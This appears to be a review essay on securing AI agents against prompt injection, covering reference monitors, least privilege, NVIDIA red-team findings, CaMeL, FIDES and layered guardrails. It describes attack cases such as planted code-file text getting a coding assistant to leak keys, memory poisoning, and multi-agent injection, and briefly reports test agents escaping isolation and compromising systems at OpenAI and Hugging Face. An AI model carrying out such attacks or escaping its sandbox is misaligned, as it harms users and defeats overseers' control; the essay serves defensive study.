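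*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, compares the model to a program running on a computer. The operating system doesn't assume the program is well behaved, so it checks each request to open a file or use the network, and the program can't skip the check. The researchers want agents to be checked in the same way. Ordinary code, which they call a reference monitor, would compare every action an agent requested with a policy before it ran. An authorised user, administrator or developer would set the policy, and nothing the agent read could give it more permissions.

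This arrangement works the same way whether the model sent a forbidden request because it obeyed a planted instruction, made a mistake or pursued a goal that nobody intended. A guardrail that looks for attacks in incoming text would miss the last two cases.

The arrangement still needs a policy. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so a model reading the outsider's email shouldn't have access either. The rule doesn't depend on detecting anything, because even if the model does exactly what the outsider wants, the outsider gains no new powers. CaMeL, a research system from Google and ETH Zurich, goes further and rebuilds the application around an untrusted model.

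*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its case with eleven attacks that outsiders had demonstrated on real agents, including products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It classifies all eleven as involving information flowing where it should not have, and six as involving an agent with more access than its task required. The paper also blames excessive access in its discussion of a seventh attack, in which planted text entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and leaked later conversations.

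One of the eleven shows how a deterministic control can fail. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. Its developers had exempted one common network command that could also send data out, so the rule let that command run without approval every time. Text planted in a code file could therefore get the assistant to leak secret keys without the user's consent.

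The eleven cases are weaker evidence than they may appear. The researchers chose them and diagnosed them afterwards, when it is easy to name a neglected principle. They did not rebuild the products with better controls and attack them again. The cases show that each attack passed through a point where a control was missing, but not what share of future attacks such controls would stop.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer trains the employee but expects some customers to lie successfully, so the payment system limits how much the employee can refund. The paper says that "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text as malicious or normal, don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It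 gives no detection rates. Its example of such an attack is a 2025 email, written like routine office correspondence, that succeeded in half of the tests.

In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. For the others, the company built Safe Url, a check designed to detect when a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Safe Url is a guardrail because it inspects the model's output, but it uses an approach from older security engineering, checking where information is going rather than whether text looks hostile.

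The code that enforces security controls also has to withstand the model's attempts to get around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that agents may find weaknesses in their sandboxes, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. The NCSC's interim advice still relies mainly on containment. It recommends that organisations block network connections by default, give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and be able to halt any agent immediately. It also advises them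 not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model.

### Three findings from a red team

A red team attacks a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. NVIDIA's AI red team has assessed dozens of applications. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* describes the team's three most significant findings, and each has a conventional fix.

The first concerns applications that run code written by the model. Developers often do this for something harmless, such as drawing a chart. But an attacker who can influence the model can influence the code, and may be able to run commands on the server. The team advises developers to let the model choose only from a fixed set of permitted functions. If an application has to run new code, it should do so in a sandbox. The team doesn't consider guardrails around the code-running step an adequate substitute, because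 attackers can disguise a command in several layers.

The second problem is permissions on retrieved documents. Many applications copy an organisation's documents into a searchable store and fetch relevant passages for the model. The copy may not preserve the original permissions if the application collected everything through one account with broad access, or it may not yet reflect a recent change. The permissions may also have been wrong at the source. In each case, users can get answers based on documents they shouldn't have access to. The fix is to enforce the permissions of the user who is asking.

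The store can also accept text from too many people. If it includes a user's email, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. NVIDIA admits that this is hard to fix, because a summary of the day's mail has to cover every sender to be useful. It suggests excluding outside email or keeping it as a separate source, and letting users choose whose documents to search. Most of NVIDIA's suggested fixes are conventional, but they include guardrail checks on whether retrieved text is relevant to the question.

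The third finding is that links and images in responses can leak private data through their web addresses. Web developers already have a control for images called a content security policy, which tells the browser to load them only from approved sites. The application can show a link's full address before the user opens it, or remove links altogether. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicised this kind of leak in mid-2023, but the team was still finding it.

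These findings come from the team's own assessments, not a random sample of AI applications. The team gives no counts, and "most significant" is its own judgement, so readers can't tell from the list how common each flaw is. Still, the list shows that experienced attackers keep finding serious flaws that developers could have fixed with familiar methods. NVIDIA also publishes a guardrail toolkit, so it had no obvious commercial reason to downplay guardrails.

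### Old web flaws reached through a model

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, examined how an attacker might reach eight classic kinds of web flaw through a language model. They found documented cases of five and constructed the other three by analogy. The model usually gave the attacker a way to influence a component that trusted its output, rather than creating the flaw itself. In one reported case, a public chatbot revealed other customers' addresses because it looked up any order a visitor asked about without checking that the order was theirs. An ordinary web page without that check would have had the same flaw.

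The two researchers also looked at Guardrails AI, a framework with a collection of ready-made checks called validators. These did not directly apply to most of the eight flaws, and the one exception they identified was a validator for SQL queries. Supporters of existing controls can reasonably cite this as a gap in what guardrails cover. It is weaker evidence of how well guardrails perform, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report no tests of the validators. The researchers conclude that guardrail frameworks should add checks for more of these flaws.

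The researchers tested one flaw, in which an attacker gets a server to contact private pages that outsiders can't reach. They built a concert-ticket assistant with a tool that fetched any web address the model supplied, and deliberately left out the usual protections. They then tried four attacks through the chat window on seven models, with ten trials of each. Five models fell for at least one attack, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt.

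The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped all four attacks on every model. They also planted an attack in a concert review that the assistant would read while answering an innocent user. With the new instructions, this attack's success rate fell from five in ten to zero against OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, but rose from six in ten to ten in ten against Meta's Llama 3.3. The attack failed against the other five models with or without the new instructions.

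A list of permitted addresses is normally a deterministic control, but the model may not follow it if it is only in the system prompt. The same list in the code that fetches pages would apply regardless of the model's input. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian go further and recommend that the model supply only a concert's identifier, from which the application builds the address. They consider such controls in the application the most important protection, and would add network rules that stop the server from reaching private pages.

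They didn't test these fixes. The principle hardly needs an experiment, since a tool that accepts no web addresses can't receive a malicious one, but a programmer can still implement it incorrectly. The comparison between models is rougher because all ten trials of an attack took place in one conversation, where earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The tests also date from April 2026.

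### What input validation can still do

David C's argument is also a problem for some existing controls, including input validation, which is among the oldest. Input validation checks that what a user enters has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. An email has no expected form beyond being text, so a validator can't separate an ordinary message from one with a planted instruction. David C wrote the article partly because he had noticed experienced web security specialists assuming the old approach would work. Lai and Spring had made a related concession in 2023, writing that inputs designed to mislead a model differ in practice from what standard validation handles.

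Even parameterised queries lose some of their value when the application lets the model write the whole query. They protect a query whose structure a programmer has already written, but an attacker who influences the model can change the structure itself, and there may be no placeholder left to protect. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore call such queries necessary but insufficient. They would also give the model a read-only database account, limit which tables it can use, and have ordinary code reject destructive queries.

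Validating a model's output works better than simply putting old input filters in front of it. Tool calls are much more regular than inputs such as emails, because they have named fields for things like an order number, a date or a recipient. Code can check that an order belongs to the logged-in user, and the result doesn't depend on what the model has read. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends doing this check in the system that holds the data, so that the model never decides whether an action is allowed.

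Existing security controls work well when rules can separate right actions from wrong ones, but badly when the rules permit several actions and the user wanted only one of them. For example, if an assistant may write to any colleague, code can confirm that the recipient is a colleague but not that they are the right one. The designer then has to narrow the permission or have the system ask the user.

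Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents, because it requires knowing the task in advance. A phone app does a fairly fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs beforehand, but an agent's task changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have the same access to every tool whether or not the current task needs it. Providers' advice to enable tools only when needed is least privilege applied by hand. Agents that operate a whole browser, computer or phone are especially hard to restrict this way. The paper concludes that least privilege is necessary, but that developers should combine it with defences that separate instructions from data.

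Automatically translating a user's request into an exact policy is still an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. The case for existing controls is therefore strongest for applications with a narrow job, because the designer can write the policy once.

### The email assistant with fewer permissions

An assistant that summarises the morning's messages and declines clashing meetings has a narrow job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a similar product, an email assistant that can write to any inbox, as an example of bad design. A designer who followed their advice would give the assistant its own identity, access to one user's mailbox, and credentials that expire when the job is done.

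OWASP gives the example of an assistant meant only to summarise mail. The developer has installed a ready-made mail tool that can also send messages, and a planted instruction gets the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP lists three ways to prevent this. The developer can choose a tool that only reads mail, give the assistant read-only credentials, or have the user review each draft and press send. Limiting how many messages the assistant can send per hour would reduce the damage without preventing the attack.

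Declining meetings requires only limited power to act. Calendar invitations record start and end times in a standard format, so ordinary code can find clashes without showing the invitations to the model. The model only has to interpret the user's request and call a tool that declines clashing invitations. That tool can use fixed wording, so its replies can't carry private information. If the tool declines only invitations that the user hasn't answered, an outsider can't displace a meeting the user has accepted by sending an invitation for the same hour.

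The privilege rule limits what the assistant can access while it reads outside mail. An outsider can send the user a message but can't read the user's other messages. Strictly applied, the rule therefore gives the model one outside message at a time, with no other mail and no tools. The application displays the summary but doesn't pass it to a model with more access, because the summary may still contain the planted instruction.

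| Action | Permission the assistant holds | While the model reads outside mail | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise messages | Read this user's mailbox | Only the current message | None |
| Decline clashing meetings | Decline unanswered invitations in fixed wording | Removed | None, because code checks the clash |
| Reply to a message | Save a draft | Removed | The user checks the recipient, text and attachments, then sends |
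| Delete mail or change forwarding settings | None | None | The user does it without the assistant |

The designer should decide which of the agent's actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against leaving that decision to the agent, since an attacker who controls the agent would then control the approvals too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people may approve requests they don't understand. Requiring approval only for outgoing mail limits the number of requests and gives the user something specific to check.

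Under this design, the stranger's instruction to forward private documents fails even if the model follows it and no part of the system recognises the message as an attack. The model has access only to the stranger's message and has no tool for sending anything. The application doesn't load any link or image the model puts in the summary.

The restrictions remove useful features. The assistant can't answer "What has this client agreed to so far?", because that means reading many messages together, some of them from outside. The designer could let the model read the whole thread for such questions, as long as it can't send anything out. OpenAI's analysis supports this compromise, since an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The designer can't safely exempt mail from colleagues, however, because a colleague may forward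 a stranger's message and the mail server identifies only the sender.

The stranger can still influence the summary. A planted instruction might lead the assistant to report that the user's bank has asked them to call a particular number, and the user may trust this more from the assistant than from an unknown sender. Restricting the assistant's permissions can't prevent this, because it must be allowed to write text for its user.

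## The case for redesigning the application around an untrusted model

The email assistant with fewer permissions loses its tools whenever it reads outside mail, so it can't find an address in a message and then send a file there. Some security researchers want to keep features like this by rebuilding the application so that it can use what a stranger wrote without letting that text determine its actions.

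Most of these designs rely on information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. Its older tools follow values through code line by line. They don't work on language models because there is no precise way yet to trace which parts of a prompt produced which parts of a response.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger an action with harmful side effects once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they ask what more limited agents can do safely.

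Much of this work builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison published in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues based CaMeL on this pattern and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### How CaMeL works

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's design before extending it. CaMeL has three main parts, called here the planner, the reader and the interpreter.

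The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. Before the application fetches any email or web page, the planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out the tool calls, their order and any conditions.

The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as Bob's address from a list of messages, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, a second model without tools. The reader returns a value in the form the program specifies, and the interpreter stores it in a variable without passing it to the planner. A planted instruction that takes over the reader can, at most, make it return a wrong value.

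A wrong value can still do damage if it is the address a confidential file is sent to. The interpreter therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function the deployer wrote. The policy receives the proposed call, its arguments and their tags, and returns an allow or deny decision with a reason.

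### One program, two outcomes

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, decline any meeting that clashes with the calendar, and send the contract to the address in the accountant's message. The planner might write this:

```
messages = read_messages("this morning")
summary  = reader("Summarise these messages", messages)

for invitation in unanswered_invitations():
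    if clashes(invitation, my_calendar()):
        decline(invitation)

address  = reader("Find the accountant's address", messages)
contract = get_file("contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)

show_user(summary)
```

One of the messages is from the stranger and contains planted instructions to forward private documents. The reader processes that message and may well try to follow the instructions. But the reader has no tool for forwarding anything, and no line of the program forwards those documents, so the attack fails even if no component recognises it.

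The line that sends the contract is riskier, because the recipient's address comes from the mail. Suppose the deployer's policy allows attachments to go only to people who may already read them, and the contract's tag lists the user and the accountant. If the reader returns the accountant's address, the interpreter finds it on the list and sends the email.

Now suppose the stranger's message persuades the reader that the accountant has a new address. The program reaches the same line with the same contract, but it now holds the stranger's address. That address isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the call. More convincing wording couldn't change the result, because the policy checks the tags and never interprets the message.

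The policy would also block the email if the accountant really had changed address. The interpreter can't distinguish the two cases, so the user would have to confirm the new address.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses "control-flow integrity", a term from older systems security, for the property that CaMeL provides even with no policies. The paper defines an agent as having this property if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

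Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the program takes. In the example above, an outsider who sends an invitation for a busy hour causes the assistant to decline it. That is harmless, but a looser plan gives outsiders more influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an extreme case from a run of CaMeL with its policies off. One test task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them, and an attack succeeded.

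CaMeL also trusts the user. It doesn't address jailbreaks or harmful content, and if the user pastes text from a malicious website into the request, the planner will read it. It doesn't ensure that the reader's output is true either, so the stranger can still plant a false claim in the summary.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several gaps in that tracking. CaMeL updates a variable's tags only on the branch that the program takes, so a variable can reveal a secret by staying unchanged. Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted. When a program fails, CaMeL uses the error messages to try again, in a loop that the data tracking doesn't cover. It censors those messages, but without a formal guarantee that nothing leaks. Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming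 language for agents and proving its security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A different problem appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the others, one searched a database and one sent messages. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

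The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a line that emailed the data out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. They tested the fix on five models, again without policies. Attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels.

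### How many tasks CaMeL can still do

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. It combines these tasks with planted instructions and measures whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether the attack succeeds.

CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation counted two attacks as successes, one of them only because the agent had quoted some hotel reviews word for word.

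An application redesigned this way completes far fewer tasks. In the *SecureClaw* run, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%) without an attack. With no defence, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of the same set in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, and the older GPT-4.1 completed 75.3%.

Two other teams tested CaMeL with and without its policies. Garby and colleagues ran each of 16 banking tasks three times, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports results for the 21 Slack tasks. The table shows how many tasks CaMeL completed when it was not under attack.

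| Setting and model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack, GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

All three sets of results come from teams presenting rival systems, who had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best score. But the two teams that tested CaMeL with and without its policies used different tasks and mostly different models, and both found that the policies prevented CaMeL from completing far more than a third of the tasks it could otherwise do.

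In the banking tests, the split between planner and reader stopped all but 5 of 622 attack runs with CaMeL's policies off. With the policies on, CaMeL stopped all 588 runs that finished, but the number of completed tasks fell by nearly half. The benchmark understates the policies' usefulness. In about two-thirds of the banking combinations, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in the plan, so planning first is enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the remaining third.

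A careful designer would want to block some of the lost tasks anyway. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, which is what an attacker wants it to do. AgentDojo scores a refusal on these tasks as a failure, even if a real bank would prefer the agent to stop and ask.

Better models reduce the loss in task completion that comes from planning before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL, without policies, on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. In some tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result.

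AgentDojo is becoming less useful for measuring the security benefit of this redesign, because its attacks rarely succeed against the newest models even without defenses. In the multi-agent version, attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of 949 attempts, against Fable 5 in 1.5%, and against GPT-5.5 in none. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since testers in a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model they tried. For the newest models, the case for CaMeL therefore depends mainly on the reasoning behind its guarantee.

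The extra computation is easier to accept. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which favours a filter-based defence, reports that on the median task CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

### Simpler designs

Many applications don't need a custom interpreter. Beurer-Kellner, Debenedetti and colleagues describe six patterns for limiting what untrusted text can do, and give CaMeL as their example of the fifth.

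| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request that the list doesn't cover, and any reasoning about results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Changing course after seeing the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
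| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only as named variables | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Replies that draw on how the user phrased the request |

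The map-reduce pattern limits the damage a malicious file can do by having a separate model read each file. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file, instructions in a malicious file can make it collect other documents too. With map-reduce, each model answers only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

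Context minimisation is the one pattern meant mainly to stop attacks by the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The chatbot first turns the request into a database search. The application then deletes the customer's message, so the instructions never reach the model that writes the quote.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply the patterns to an email and calendar assistant. They expect the assistant to lose little usefulness by planning its actions first, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what a message says. But the pattern doesn't protect the content of those actions. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, text planted in the email could still get the assistant to hide private information in the reply. Even a watchful user might approve the reply, because the private information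 may not be visible on the screen.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, relies more directly on information-flow control. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it can react to what happens. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES limits what the planner may do after each step.

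Each piece of data carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted. The other, $R$, is the set of people who may read it. When the application combines data $x$ and $y$ into a new piece of data $z$, the result is trusted only if both parts were, and its readers are the people who could read both:

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

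The planner's conversation has labels too, so once the planner reads one untrusted email, its later decisions count as untrusted. FIDES applies two main rules before a tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it was trusted, and data may go only to recipients permitted to read it. The second rule wouldn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it would limit who could receive private data.

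On its own, this scheme would disable the planner as soon as it opened the mailbox. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL does. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, which makes its conversation untrusted, or it can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents.

The third option lets the planner handle some tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar.

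1. The planner calls the mail tool, and FIDES stores the messages in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request. FIDES forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer. A single yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so the deployer's policy can let the planner continue.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the time and participants into another variable.
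5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A stranger can put a false meeting in the calendar this way, but can't get the planner to do anything else.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded, and against FIDES with its policies, none did. However, the researchers had labeled as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used. A deployer doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, so the test shows that the rules work when the labels are right but gives little evidence of how often people will get them right.

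FIDES also completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. Its completion rate was 59% rather than 75% on office tasks, 41% rather than 70% on travel, 52.5% rather than 98.8% on banking and 47.6% rather than 93.3% on Slack. The average across the four settings fell from about 84% to 50%. An ordinary agent under the same policies averaged about 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the agent under the same policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

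The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that uses a computer through its screen normally takes a screenshot after each click and uses it to choose the next action. CaMeL doesn't let its planner see the screen, which might seem to make such agents impossible.

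In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. The planner writes a program with branches for situations such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open, and a quarantined model identifies which one applies. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

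The team reports keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. The protected agent completed 62 of them when the researchers gave it five attempts at each task and counted the best. It completed only 31 (28%) on the first attempt, so an agent that gets one try would fail most of the tasks it could complete without the defence.

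The defence used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

Policies are also much weaker when an agent operates a screen. A call to send an email has a clear meaning that code can check, but a click at certain coordinates could close a banner or confirm a payment. An attacker who controls part of a page can make it look like something the agent has planned to click. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model for confirmation, but attacks got past both checks. They conclude that any defence against this kind of deception will be probabilistic. An agent that operates a screen would therefore still need something like a guardrail, even with a fixed plan.

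### Writing the policies

Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their tests partly because choosing them would have meant many arbitrary decisions, but a deployer has to make those decisions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the two FIDES rules are enough for most practical purposes. Using only those two would leave fewer rules to write, but someone would still have to decide whether each data source is trustworthy and who may read it. Any mistakes in an organisation's file permissions would carry over to the labels.

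Tools need more documentation too. An ordinary agent can infer the structure of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for output it will never see, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of what every tool returns. They regard this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may use a lot of computation before the interpreter blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval to disconnect a computer from the network. An agent could spend a long time analysing an alert and then fail because its plan never asked for approval.

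CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and searches for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of it to the planner, which can add the missing approval. A language model can help translate rules from English into the checker's formal notation. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops, and rules that depend on actual values still have to be checked when the program runs.

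### Approvals, and plans that come from untrusted text

Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents exaggerates how much functionality the defense removes. Many agents already ask for permission before doing anything consequential. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, can read files on its own but asks before most other actions. Benchmarks count every task the undefended agent finishes, as if a person had approved each step, but they give the defended agent no approvals.

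One proposal is to count approvals as well as completed tasks. Prudentia, an agent from the same work, knows the policies and takes them into account when planning. With no approvals, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

Part of the saving comes from asking the user to endorse a whole email as trustworthy instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, an agent that has read it would normally need ten approvals, but Prudentia can do all ten after one endorsement. The user has to notice anything malicious before endorsing the email, because a planted eleventh job would run without a further question. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would agree, so their figures don't measure how often people would endorse a malicious message.

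Tasks like this, in which untrusted text determines what to do, are the hardest for all these designs. Costa and colleagues classified about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on the data. Yes-or-no questions help if the designer can list the possible actions beforehand. Otherwise the agent has to refuse, ask the user, or trust the text.

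Garby and colleagues measured how much trusting the text can improve task completion. Their agent, Randori, can endorse untrusted data when its plan requires it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking attempts with its rules on, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on. When the researchers removed Randori's ability to endorse data, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% on another. With so few tasks, the exact differences are uncertain.

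Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's designers considered it outside the threats the system was meant to stop. In these attacks, the agent does what the user asked, with a tool the user meant it to use. Randori blocked the attack when it couldn't endorse data, but then it also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file.

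## The case for using both, and what it costs

An agent that pays bills from a file will sometimes encounter a fake bill. A guardrail might detect that the supplier's account number has changed. If it doesn't, a spending limit caps the loss. Supporters of the layered view argue more generally that guardrails reduce the number of harmful requests that get through, and existing controls limit the damage from those that do.

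Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe using both as Google's own practice. A policy engine made of ordinary code checks each action before it happens. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. But a fixed rule works poorly when an agent reads a document and then sends an email, because the user may have asked for that or an attacker may be stealing the document. A guard model can take the context into account, but it can also be fooled, so Díaz, Kern and Olive consider guard models inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

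Microsoft (2025) assumes that some prompt injections will get past its detectors and designs its products so that these do no harm. It compares this to operating system protections that make programming errors hard to exploit even when nobody has found and fixed them. Oracle similarly uses permissions to control what an application can reach and guardrails to inspect the content that passes through it. Red Hat lists guardrails as one of seven layers, and AWS's *Security* guidance recommends least privilege and monitoring alongside guardrails and response filters.

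Most of these companies sell guardrails. AWS has Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft has Prompt Shields, Google has Model Armor and Oracle has a guardrail service in its cloud. Red Hat's article names no guardrail product but ends by offering consulting. The cloud companies also sell the identity and permission systems they recommend alongside guardrails, so their agreement is weak evidence that customers need both. Their guidance also doesn't measure how much a second layer adds, an omission that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes in recommendations for layered controls generally.

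### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks and a permission check misses 10%. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 get past the filter. If the two layers fail independently, the permission check stops 90% of those 500, and 50 attacks (0.5%) succeed. But if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the permission check, all 500 succeed, and the combined miss rate is 5%, the same as with the filter alone.

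Real pairs usually fall somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that check the same input:

$$P = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

$P$ is the share of attacks that get past both layers, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' separate miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Each $s$ is the standard deviation of one layer's results, counting a miss as 1 and a stop as 0, so $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.3 gives a combined miss rate of about 2.5%, five times the 0.5% for independent layers. The correlation can't exceed about 0.69 in this example, and at that value the combined rate reaches 5%.

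The calculation also holds only if both layers can stop the harm. A permission check misses every request for weapons instructions, so the combined miss rate is the filter's 5%. Conversely, if an email assistant has no tool for sending mail, a filter adds no protection against injected instructions to send it.

The permission check's 10% figure also depends on which attacks are tried. An attacker who knows which actions the rules permit can choose one of those, so that only the filter could stop the attack.

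### Which layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers of checks on 560 agent actions that a good check should block, and measured how often the layers missed the same ones. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were general-purpose language models that judged each proposed action.

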